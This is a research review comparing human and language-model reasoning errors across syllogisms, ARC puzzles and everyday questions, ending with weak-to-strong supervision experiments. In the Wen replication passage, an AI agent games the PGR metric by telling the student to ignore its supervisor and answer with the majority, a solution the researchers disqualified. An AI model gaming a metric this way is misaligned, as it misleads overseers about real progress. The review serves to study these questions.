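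The models almost never answered "nothing follows", which is correct for 37 of the pairs. People are reluctant to give that answer too, but much less so. The prompt partly explains the models' low rate, because they gave the answer far more often when they judged each conclusion separately. Eisape and colleagues based most of their analysis on the other 27 pairs.

On those syllogisms, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time. PaLM 2 Small and Large both outscored people, with Small slightly ahead. Of the models, PaLM 2 Small also had the highest correlation with people in how often it gave each conclusion, right or wrong.

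The two larger models, PaLM 2 Small and Large, avoided some human errors. For example, if some bakers are artists and no bakers are chemists, then some artists (the ones who bake) are not chemists. People reach this conclusion barely more often than chance, but both models reached it much more often.

Other errors persisted at every size. When told that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists. That doesn't follow, because an artist could be a chemist who doesn't bake. People gave the expected answer, that some chemists are not artists, only 3% of the time. All four models did very badly on this problem, and the larger ones did no better.

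Eisape and colleagues call an error a fallacy when people tend to give the same wrong answer to a problem. The larger PaLM 2 models made fewer errors than the smaller ones but were somewhat more prone to the typical human fallacies. They also resembled people more closely in which problems led them to fallacies.

Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters performed differently on the same tests. They were about as accurate as people overall, but they failed some problems that people find easy and solved others that people find hard. The larger models resembled people slightly less on fallacies. The PaLM 2 trend may therefore be specific to that model family.

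The researchers also compared the models with a computer simulation of human reasoning. The simulation generates a few individuals who fit the premises, draws a conclusion from them and sometimes searches for a counterexample. The larger PaLM 2 models gave answers more like those of simulations that often search for counterexamples, even when the researchers compared only the wrong answers. For Llama 2, the trend disappeared in that comparison.

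### Content effects in three tasks

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) directly studies how content affects reasoning. A later version compares 985 people with five models, including the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla and the medium and large versions of PaLM 2.

In the easiest task, people and models completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". Nearly all did well whether or not the premise was believable. On syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed. Models also tended to get the same syllogisms right as people did, even among those with the same combination of logic and belief.

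The large PaLM 2 was generally more accurate than the medium version, but its content effects were not consistently weaker. People mostly accepted believable conclusions whether or not they were valid, but paid more attention to validity when a conclusion was unbelievable. The large PaLM 2 showed the same pattern, while the medium version and Chinchilla judged mainly by believability in both cases.

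The hardest task was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you must turn over D and 7, since only a card with a D and no 3 would break it. People tend to choose D and 3, the cards the rule mentions. Psychologists call this tendency matching bias. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show two drinks and two ages.

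Models also did better with realistic rules, but their errors differed from people's. They made fewer matching errors and more often chose a card to which the rule didn't apply, such as the F. These differences depended partly on how the researchers scored the models' answers, and one alternative method brought some models closer to people.

### What newer reasoning models do

The results from PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Chinchilla are out of date. Many current models are trained with reinforcement learning to reach correct answers through long chains of reasoning, and the best of them make almost no errors on simple syllogisms. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters, got 99.5% right and did almost equally well whether logic and belief agreed or conflicted.

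Poddar and colleagues measured belief bias as accuracy when logic and belief agree minus accuracy when they conflict. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest bias, at 47 percentage points, and the less accurate models generally had larger biases. But the measure is flawed because the researchers counted 122 of the 160 conclusions as unbelievable, including those made of nonsense words such as "blargs". As a result, most of the problems on which logic and belief agree are invalid arguments, and most of those on which they conflict are valid. A model that called every argument invalid, whatever its content, would score 78% when logic and belief agree and 26% when they conflict, an apparent belief bias of 52 points.

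The last column of this table estimates the bias each model would show if it accepted valid and invalid arguments at its actual rates but ignored believability.

| Model | Accuracy | Valid arguments accepted | Reported bias | Bias expected without any belief effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 42% | +21 | +10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59% | 16% | +47 | +43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 51% | +13 | +14 |
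| Llama 3.3 70B | 70% | 47% | +32 | +23 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5% | 99% | +1 | +1 |

Llama 3.2 3B's bias comes almost entirely from rejecting nearly everything, the opposite of the main human error. The part of the bias that this doesn't explain is largest in the smallest and largest Llama models, so these results show no sign that belief bias shrinks or grows with model size.

Reasoning models do less well on the Wason task. In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) compared rules about duties, such as a nurse having to wear gloves when there is blood, with arbitrary rules about letters and numbers. Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, was right on 98% of the duty rules but only 53% of the arbitrary ones. Like people, it had trouble with arbitrary rules, though fewer than 10% of people solve the standard version of the task.

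The Gemma 3 models, which have no such reasoning training, show how this contrast changes with size.

| Model | Duty rules | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78% | 39% |

The 4B model is closest to people on the arbitrary rules, but only because it fails at nearly everything. It improves little on the kind of rule that helps people most. Across the models, errors on duty rules mostly fitted matching bias, the tendency to choose cards that match the words of the rule. But when reasoning models turned over unnecessary cards on arbitrary rules, those cards tended not to match the rule's words.

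Reasoning training can also move a model away from the ordinary meaning of words. In everyday speech, "all unicorns are hairy" suggests that there are unicorns. Traditional logic makes the same assumption, but modern logic doesn't. *A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that when Qwen3-8B answered in English about things that exist, its judgements matched modern logic 70% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it.

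This affects what counts as an error. In the earlier example, the conclusion that some chemists are not artists follows only if bakers exist, so a strictly modern reasoner would answer "nothing follows" and be marked wrong. Zang and colleagues' test can't establish their claim that small models follow traditional logic, because every argument in it is valid by traditional rules. Qwen3-0.6B could have got its perfect traditional score in English by accepting every argument.

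People also infer more from an "if" than logic allows. Many would take "if you mow the lawn, I'll pay you" to mean that they won't be paid if they don't mow it. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with people in four languages. People in every language drew inferences of this general kind, while some models followed the logical definition of "if" perfectly and did not draw them.

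Models that are better at logic are not less biased on every kind of problem. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compares reasoning models from four families with matched non-reasoning models on 30 tests of cognitive bias, and finds no evidence that the reasoning models are less biased. On average, though, the models deviate in the opposite direction from the human bias, except on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen.

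### A theory that predicts the wrong answer

In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for human fallacies in language models using the erotetic theory of reasoning ("erotetic" means "concerning questions"), which predicts which wrong conclusion people will draw. According to the theory, people treat a statement of the form "either this or that" as a question with several possible answers. When they learn something new, they keep the possibility that matches it best and drop the others, sometimes too early.

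Suppose that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. You then learn that Sally has a king. About 60% of people conclude that Mary has an ace, but this doesn't follow, because John could have a queen and another player a jack while Sally also has a king. The theory predicts this error because a king appears only in the possibility that includes Mary's ace, so people who learn of Sally's king accept that possibility and stop considering John's queen.

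The researchers used a program based on the theory to combine and alter premises until the program predicted a definite but invalid conclusion. They set the resulting 383 usable problems in imaginary worlds, with themes such as alchemy and astronomy, so that models could not rely on familiar puzzles. They asked 38 models what, if anything, followed from the premises. Software then checked whether each answer was valid and, if not, whether the theory predicted it.

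fallacy rate = wrong answers that the theory predicts / all wrong answers

Richardson and colleagues measured each model's capability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Accuracy on these problems averaged 40.6% and had practically no correlation with the rating, but more capable models tended to have higher fallacy rates. The rank correlation (rho) between rating and fallacy rate was 0.360, with p = 0.0265, so a correlation this strong would be unusual if the two were unrelated. For the 19 models with estimates of training compute, a more direct measure of size, rho between compute and fallacy rate was 0.489.

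A rho of 0.360 is modest, with capability accounting for only about 13% of the variation in the models' ranking by fallacy rate. The p-value is also calculated as if the 38 models were independent, although many come from the same developers and probably share training data and methods.

The comparison relies on a theory to predict human errors, because nobody gave the 383 problems to people. Experiments on other problems support the theory, but on these problems it may predict errors that people wouldn't make or miss errors that they would. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) and *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) have since compared people and models item by item on other reasoning tasks.

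Another possible explanation for the trend is that a stronger model's wrong answers match the theory more often simply because they are more coherent. A weak model may give muddled wrong answers, which are unlikely to match any particular prediction.

The flat accuracy is hard to interpret too. Any conclusion that followed from the premises counted as correct, even a restatement of one of them, so a weak model could score well without solving the syllogisms. The reasoning models had a limited thinking budget, and the published example prompts include an instruction to answer immediately. The result is therefore weak evidence of how current reasoning models perform with plenty of time.

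### Reversing the premises

The order of a syllogism's premises doesn't affect which conclusions are valid, but it does affect which conclusions people draw. Richardson and colleagues therefore reversed the premises of the same problems to see whether models would still commit the fallacies.

The first premise of one problem was that either reality warping is matter-moving or precognition is space-bending. The second was that reality warping either is or is not matter-moving. Gemma-2-9B wrongly concluded that reality warping is matter-moving. The second premise adds no information, but it repeats one of the possibilities in the first. With the premises reversed, the model correctly did not draw that conclusion.

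Reversal typically corrected between a third and a half of a model's fallacies, and the effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. Of the eight models known to have 9 billion parameters or fewer, only Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3-mini showed a significant effect. Reversal corrected similar proportions of the other six models' fallacies, so those models may have committed too few fallacies for a reliable test.

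This is good evidence that order affects these models, but weaker evidence for the theory's explanation of why. In the Gemma example, the paper lists the same predicted fallacy for both orders, so the theory doesn't explain why the model avoided it after the reversal. The reversed problem also had a different imaginary setting. And a model that answers a question twice may correct itself by chance, which would add to the number of corrected fallacies.

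### Larger models predict reading times worse

Reading times show the opposite trend. People take longer to read words they don't expect, and researchers can estimate how unexpected a word is from the probability a language model gives it. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters, against the reading times of 191 people. Within each family, the larger the model, the worse it predicted reading times. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) traces the problem mainly to rare words. Large models are trained on so much text that they predict these words far better than people can, and so underestimate how long people will spend on them. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts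 Human Reading Times Best*, found that most models fit reading times best after about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, and that a model can also be too small to capture human expectations. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) still describes the cause as not fully understood.

### Are small models' reasoning errors more human?

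On logic problems, small models' errors are probably less like people's than those of larger models without reasoning training. To commit the ace-and-king fallacy, a reasoner has to follow the premises well enough to notice that Sally's king matches one of the possibilities. Small models often fail before that point because they reject nearly every argument or get even rules about duties wrong, which people find easier.

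The evidence for this is not strong. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 gave opposite results on fallacies, and the trend across the 38 models is modest. *CogBattery* (2026), which compares models with published human data on 13 kinds of cognitive task, finds that larger models do not consistently match the human data more closely.

Reasoning training also seems to end any trend towards more human errors. It removes most errors on simple syllogisms, and some of those that remain are errors people don't make. Models of middling ability may therefore be the most likely to make human errors, since they can follow an argument but have had little training in checking it. PaLM 2 Small, the second largest of its family, is one example. A researcher who wants a model to stand in for people who commit a particular fallacy should test it for that fallacy directly, because a weaker model may only make more errors of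 other kinds.

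## Grid puzzles and everyday cause-and-effect questions

In two 2026 studies, people and models worked on the same reasoning problems, and the results for weak models seem to conflict. On abstract grid puzzles, the weaker the model, the easier its errors were to tell from human ones. On everyday questions about cause and effect, a model with 12 billion parameters matched people more closely than much stronger models.

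### Turning a wrong grid into a program

The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, filling in the answer cell by cell. In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the odd one out, which turns red. The most common wrong answer made the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

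In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues tried to recover the rule behind each wrong answer. The human answers came from *H-ARC* (2024), for which about 1,700 online participants attempted five puzzles each. The method has five steps:

1. Take a program that solves the puzzle correctly, written in a small language with 160 operations such as rotating a grid or finding the most common colour.
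2. Discard wrong answers that probably don't come from a wrong rule. These are blank grids, copies of grids on the screen, and larger grids with only one or two wrong cells.
3. Show a language model the puzzle, the correct program and one of the remaining wrong answers. Ask it to change up to two, four or eight lines so that the program produces that answer.
4. Delete any lines that no longer affect the result, and run the program. Keep it only if it reproduces the wrong answer, with up to two cells' difference allowed on larger grids.
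5. Compare the length of the new program with that of the correct one.

This reproduced 49% of people's wrong attempts. On the 400 puzzles that came with human-written solutions, the error programs were 19.1% shorter than the correct programs. Step 4 tends to shorten programs anyway, so the researchers ran the same procedure on correct answers, and those programs came out 5.2% shorter. The 13.9-percentage-point difference suggests that people had often settled on a simpler rule than the right one.

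The method can shorten a program or leave its length unchanged, but it can't lengthen one. If some people invented overly complicated rules, their errors are probably among the half that the programs failed to reproduce. However, *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) independently supports the general idea that a wrong answer often follows a sensible rule, tracing many human errors on ARC puzzles to plausible guesses about the rule.

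People may settle on a rule before checking every example. When a wrong rule fitted only some of the examples, the ones it fitted were the first or first few in 41% of cases and the last or last few in 17%. But puzzle designers may tend to put the simplest examples first, which would produce the same pattern.

### Can a classifier tell human errors from machine errors?

LeGris and colleagues applied the same method to Qwen3.5-27B and to GPT-OSS-120B, which they ran at high, medium and low reasoning effort. They then trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors. The only input for each error program was how much more or less often it used each of the 160 operations than the correct program did.

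The classifier's score is the probability that it rates a machine error as more machine-like than a human error on the same puzzle. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When the researchers pooled all the machine errors, three types of classifier scored between 0.65 and 0.69. The last row of this table gives one type's score for each configuration.

| | People | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | Medium effort | Low effort |
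|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one attempt | 60% | 81% | 72% | 51% | 25% |
| Extra shortening of error programs, in percentage points | 13.9 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 | 24.5 |
| Wrong rule fits some but not all examples | 22% | 34% | 33% | 20% | 15% |
| Error fits no category | 22% | 10% | 10% | 23% | 33% |
| Classifier score against people | – | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

People and models both tend toward simpler wrong rules, and the weaker configurations simplify more. The classifier also distinguished the weaker configurations from people more easily. But the other rows don't all show stronger configurations to be more like people. The medium-effort configuration is closest to people in how often a wrong rule fits some of the examples, and in how many errors fit none of the researchers' seven categories. It is also closest to people in accuracy.

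The classifier's trend is uncertain too. The classifier had 991 low-effort errors to learn from but only 197 from Qwen3.5-27B, so the stronger model's errors may have been harder to recognize partly because there were fewer examples. The researchers warn against attributing the differences to accuracy alone. The 95% intervals for the low-effort and high-effort scores (0.67–0.82 and 0.51–0.69) also overlap slightly.

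Machine errors involved added arithmetic in 10–16% of cases, compared with about 5% for people. People more often left out one drawing or colouring step. However, no single operation was enough to identify an error as a machine's.

Some of this may come from how the puzzles were presented, because people saw coloured squares while the models read grids of numbers. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested models on both formats, using simpler puzzles, in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the puzzles as numbers but only 6% as pictures without extra software tools. People solved 73% as pictures. When given numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro explained one puzzle by sorting the shapes by size and then by the number that stood for their colour, a mistake that a person looking at the picture could not have made.

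The classifier result gives weaker evidence than earlier work did that people and machines make different errors. *H-ARC* tested systems built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 and concluded that their errors differed in kind from people's. The systems' wrong grids and people's wrong grids each differed from the right answer in about 19% of cells, but they differed from each other in about 25%. With the newer models, the classifier often could not identify the human errors with confidence.

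### Changing one word in an everyday question

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan tested 142 people and 46 models on 433 short questions, each with two possible answers. Forty-two of the models were open-weight, with 1.5 to 33 billion parameters. The other four included GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1.

The questions fell into 11 categories, such as whether an object moves, whether it changes state, and which direction it lies in after someone turns around. Each category came in two formats, one that left out the outcome and one that left out part of the situation that led to it.

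Suppose some soup is on the stove and Ali turns it on. People and models reliably answer that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, the correct answer is that it gets colder, but people and models often still choose "warmer". People do much better when they learn that the soup got colder and have to say where it was.

Changing a detail that shouldn't matter can greatly change people's answers. In a follow-up, 79% of people correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said so about stew.

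Choosing "warmer" may not always be an error of reasoning. The answer key is based on the assumptions that the food starts out hot and that the stove is irrelevant. Someone who thinks the stove must have been mentioned for a reason could sensibly choose "warmer", and a model could learn to make the same assumption from human writing. The shared answer would then come as much from how people and models read the question as from how they reason about it.

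The participants do not seem to have been careless. Studdiford and Lupyan excluded 20 people who failed attention checks or answered implausibly fast. They also tested a second group and repeated questions that participants had got wrong. The paper gives the size of this group as 70 in most places and 49 in one. Participants who got a question wrong the first time had 3.8 times the odds of getting it wrong the second time, and participants wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

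It is unclear which questions were repeated in this check. The paper describes repeating only those that participants had answered wrongly, but calculating those odds also requires repeating questions they had answered correctly.

### How close was the match?

People answered 71% of the questions correctly. Gemma-4-12B, the model that best matched them, answered 61% correctly. Across the 22 combinations of category and format, the correlation between average human accuracy and the model's average preference for the correct answer was 0.89.

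Within each combination, Studdiford and Lupyan then compared each participant's answers with the participants' average and with Gemma-4-12B's answers. In 15 of the 22 combinations, the model predicted individual participants' answers as well as the human average did.

The result is striking for a model of this size, but the test would miss many real differences. Each combination has about 20 questions, and a participant who answered 55 of the 433 saw only two or three of those 20 on average. Gemma-4-12B was also the best match among dozens of models, so a small model chosen for other reasons would probably match less closely.

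The researchers also examined how the model's attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words, contributed to its human-like answers. Some heads responded mainly to incidental content, such as whether an object was a painting or a mountain. Others responded mainly to what determines the answer, such as whether the object was north or south of Ali. Switching off the content-sensitive heads reduced the model's match with people much more than switching off the others. This is good evidence that the model's human-like errors come from details that should not matter, but only indirect evidence that people's errors do.

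The strongest models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 answered 90% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 87%, so they avoided many of the errors that people made. The six open-weight models that best matched people all had between 12 and 33 billion parameters, so the smallest models were not the most human-like either.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Each everyday question had only two options, so a person and a model who both got it wrong must have given the same answer. Even a nine-cell ARC grid can be filled in with ten colours in a billion ways, so two solvers can give very different wrong answers. The everyday questions therefore could not have revealed the kind of difference that the classifier found.

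The measures differ too. The classifier compares the errors themselves, while a correlation shows only whether people and models find the same items hard.

The ARC study also measured the rank correlation between people's success rate on each puzzle and a model's. It was between 0.30 and 0.34 for all four configurations, so by this measure the weaker configurations were no less humanlike than the stronger ones. This removes much of the disagreement about weak models.

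People and models still agreed less on which items were hard in ARC than on which everyday questions were hard. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) provides a fairer comparison than the 0.89 for Gemma-4-12B, which is averaged over whole categories and so hides disagreements about individual questions. Arthur gave 120 people 160 questions, each with the beginning and end of a short story and two explanations of what happened in between. For the three models that Arthur analysed individually, the correlation between whether a model answered a question correctly and the share of people who did was between 0.42 and 0.63.

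Part of the remaining gap may be noise. Each ARC puzzle had only about ten human solvers, compared with about 30 people for each of Arthur's questions. Having fewer people makes the human scores less reliable, which lowers any correlation with them. LeGris and colleagues don't report how well one group of people predicts another, so we can't tell how far 0.30 is below the highest correlation possible with these scores.

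Arthur's results also make it unlikely that reasoning training explains the gap. Seven of the eight models, including GPT-OSS-120B, were reasoning models, and they still shared many errors with people. People were right 49% of the time on questions that at least three quarters of the models got wrong, compared with 85% on questions that at least three quarters got right. However, people would get about 49% by guessing, so some of the shared errors may be on questions with no clear answer.

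The type of task and the number of possible answers are therefore the more likely explanations, but these studies can't separate them because all the everyday questions had two options and all the ARC puzzles required an open answer.

Reasoning effort affects what errors look like. Raising GPT-OSS-120B's effort from low to high, with the same parameters, increased its accuracy from 25% to 72% and lowered the classifier's score from 0.74 to 0.60, but its correlation with people hardly changed. The correlation may change more on other tasks. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which uses nationwide human error rates on a decade of exam mathematics, finds that extra reasoning changes which questions models solve as well as how many.

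Neither study isolates model size. A "weak" configuration in the ARC study is mostly the same network with less reasoning, and the models in the everyday study differ in design and training as well as size. Arthur found that size did not predict how closely the length of a model's reasoning tracked people's response times, though this comparison measures effort rather than errors. GPT-OSS-20B came second of the eight models, ahead of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

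A more direct test would present ARC puzzles as multiple-choice questions, with the most common human wrong answers as the incorrect options. Researchers could give these questions to several sizes of one model family at the same reasoning effort, then compare which puzzles each model failed and which wrong answers it chose.

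## Small models as supervisors of stronger models

In alignment experiments, a small model often supplies the labels used to train a stronger one. The small model's mistakes matter less if the stronger model doesn't learn them, and whether it does depends on the kind of mistake.

Burns and colleagues made it standard to use small models as supervisors of stronger ones. They hoped for weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong student outperforms the weak supervisor that labelled its training data.

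### How the experiment works

All the models start out pretrained, which means they have already learned from a large amount of text. The experiment then has four steps:

1. Train a small model on half of a dataset, using the correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label the other half. Some of its labels are wrong.
3. Train a strong model, the student, on those labels.
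4. Train another copy of the strong model on the correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the strong model can do.

The student has no direct way to identify which labels are wrong. But it may already have learned the task in pretraining, in which case the labels only need to show it which task to do.

Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

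PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 12 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as it would have if every label had been correct.

### Language, chess and reward modelling

The models came from the GPT-4 family. Burns and colleagues tried many pairs of supervisor and student on three kinds of task.

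| Task | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of two-option language questions, on topics such as ethics and common sense | Above 0.2 even across very large gaps, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and up to 0.4 or more when supervisor and student were close in size |
| Reward modelling (predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer) | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

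Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. Larger students recovered more of the gap on language questions but less on chess puzzles. The result on reward modelling was the weakest. It is also the most relevant to oversight, because reward models bring human judgements into an assistant's training.

The researchers then changed the training so that the student could overrule its supervisor. Their confidence loss trains the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current verdict:

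target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's verdict

The training target is a weighted average of the supervisor's label, which is a probability, and the student's own prediction, which is converted to 0 or 1. The weight on the student's prediction, α, rises to 0.75 for the largest students. If the supervisor gives an answer a 20% chance of being correct but the student predicts that it is correct, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so training strengthens the student's prediction instead of reversing it.

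With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but it slightly hurt smaller students. It also relies on balanced datasets, because it makes the student label half of each batch as correct.

In chess, results were better when the small model trained a medium-sized one, which then trained a larger one, than when the small model trained the larger one directly. In reward modelling, PGR rose by 0.1 to 0.2 when the student first trained on the text of the conversations without any preferences. No method worked well on all three tasks.

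### Replications, and a weakness of the metric

The basic effect is easy to reproduce. EleutherAI, an open-model research group, had Qwen1.5-0.5B supervise Llama 3 8B and found a positive PGR on all 21 language datasets that were hard enough to show a difference between the two models. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the difference was not statistically significant. This fits the original results, in which the confidence loss helped most when the gap between supervisor and student was much larger.

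Wen and colleagues report a larger improvement from AI agents that searched for better training methods. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. However, applying one of their leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger system, produced no significant improvement.

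On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it told the student to give that answer and ignore the supervisor. The researchers disqualified this solution, but it reveals a weakness of PGR, which doesn't show whether a student has understood its supervisor or ignored it.

PGR can also be high before any training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports the students' accuracy before training, so we can calculate the PGR of an untrained student. These are the average accuracies on five sets of multiple-choice questions, and the PGRs calculated from them.

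| | OLMo2-1B supervises OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-0.6B supervises Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |
| PGR before training | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| PGR after training on the supervisor's labels | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The OLMo student has a PGR of 0.83 even though it gained less than one point from its supervisor's labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement over the untrained student. By their measure, the OLMo student improved 12% as much with the supervisor's labels as with correct labels, and the Qwen student improved 87% as much.

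The same concern applies to the original experiment. Burns and colleagues found that their largest models could do many of the language tasks almost as well after seeing five correct examples as after full training. In chess, some students did worse after training on a much weaker supervisor's labels than with no training at all.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also got the OLMo student to 80.9%, almost the ceiling, by discarding labels that were probably wrong. They used a small network to identify those labels from the supervisor's internal activity as it answered. Nobody can do that with a human supervisor, so the result depends on the supervisor being a model, even if its mistakes may resemble a human's.

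### Why the kind of mistake matters

Suppose two supervisors each choose the better of two answers 80% of the time. One makes its mistakes at random. The other always picks the longer answer, which happens to be better in 80% of cases.

The first supervisor's errors follow no pattern, so the simplest rule a student can find in its labels is the correct one. The second supervisor's labels always fit the rule "the longer answer is right" but fit the correct rule only 80% of the time. A student that learns to match those labels will learn the wrong rule, and more data will make it more confident in that rule.

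Burns and colleagues tested this in an appendix. They trained two simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of a set of science questions. The supervisor used only part of the representation and the student used all of it, so the student could copy the supervisor exactly. The student was barely more accurate than the supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became far more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

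In a third version, they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could copy. The student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor was without them. It filtered out the random errors but kept the supervisor's systematic ones.

They also made several sets of labels for the language questions, all with the small model's error rate but with the errors on different questions. For example, one set had wrong labels on the longest questions and another on random questions. PGR varied widely between the sets. Students learned the errors on long questions much faster than the small model's own errors. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

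In the most extreme test, every question included a sentence giving the supervisor's answer, so the student needed no skill to copy it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss, although the supervisor was as accurate as before. How easily a student can copy its supervisor's mistakes can therefore determine the outcome of the experiment.

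*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) found a similar contrast when a model trained on its own answers to increasingly long problems. The model's own mistakes did more damage than random mistakes in labels of comparable accuracy.

### How many mistakes do students copy?

Burns and colleagues measured how closely students imitated their supervisors by checking how often the two gave the same answer. On a two-option question, a student that was always right would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. Agreement above that level means the student shares some of the supervisor's mistakes.

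This invented example uses the accuracies from the PGR calculation above, with 100 questions:

| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Supervisor wrong | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The student agrees with the supervisor on 76 questions, well above the 60 that the supervisor answers correctly, and repeats 22 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes. In the real experiments, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy.

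The student also copied its supervisor more as training went on. When the gap between the two was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, sometimes within the first pass through the data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 0.15 on language questions and 0.05 on reward modelling. But finding the peak requires the correct answers, which the overseer of a superhuman system would not have.

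Encouragingly, Burns and colleagues found that larger students shared fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did. This surprised them, because a larger model has more capacity to learn the supervisor's labels, including the errors. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty reproducing the errors of smaller models.

At least part of the trend has a simpler explanation. When a question has two options and the supervisor is wrong, the student either shares the mistake or answers correctly. Larger students can answer more questions correctly on their own, so they would share fewer of the supervisor's mistakes even if their tendency to copy it were just as strong.

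For the same reason, the student didn't necessarily copy the mistakes it shares with its supervisor. Some questions are hard for both models, and the models' similarity also affects how many errors they share. The ceiling model, which learned from correct labels, could serve as a control. If it also missed 12 of the 40 questions the supervisor got wrong, only about 10 of the student's 22 shared mistakes would be due to the supervisor. The published agreement results don't include that comparison.

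### Would a strong model copy human mistakes more readily?

Burns and colleagues' main reservation about their method is that a strong model may copy human mistakes more easily than a small model's. Language models learn in detail what people believe and where they go wrong, because they train on vast amounts of human writing, but this training gives them much less reason to learn how small models go wrong. A strong model trained on human labels could therefore learn to answer as a person would, mistakes included, instead of giving the best answer it can. Experiments with small supervisors would then make weak-to-strong generalization look easier than it will be with human supervisors.

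The evidence for this is indirect, and some of it suggests the opposite. The TruthfulQA results suggest that larger models can learn more about human error than small ones. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, and finds that smaller networks can be more useful than larger ones where labelling errors are common. One possible reason is that larger networks learn the labellers' mistakes more thoroughly, which would be the reverse of what Burns and colleagues found when small models supervised larger ones. But those image networks were not pretrained on human writing.

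*Shape of Thought* (2025) gives a reason for doubt. Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, predicted reasoning written by other models better than correct reasoning written by people, even when the models' reasoning was completely flawed. Its initial training loss, which measures how badly it predicted the text, was 0.55 to 0.59 for the models' reasoning and 0.86 for the human reasoning. However, this result concerns the wording of long passages, and a strong model could predict human verdicts well even if it predicts human prose badly.

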